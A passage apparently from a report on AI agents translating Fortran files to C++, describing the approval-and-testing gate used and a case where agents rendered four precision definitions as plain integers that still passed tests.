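Both versions used the same gate, so the comparison does not measure the gate's effect. Before starting a new group of files, an agent had to run a program that blocked the start if three finished groups were waiting for human approval, or if a waiting group contained a file that had failed its test. To test a file, software first altered the translation and confirmed that a benchmark result changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. It then checked that the unaltered translation gave the same result as the original program.

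Even this test missed a poor translation. One Fortran file defined four levels of numerical precision, which should have become four C++ number types. In four of the six runs that Dhruv and colleagues compared on this file, the agents wrote four plain integers instead. The file passed every test because no other translated code used those definitions.
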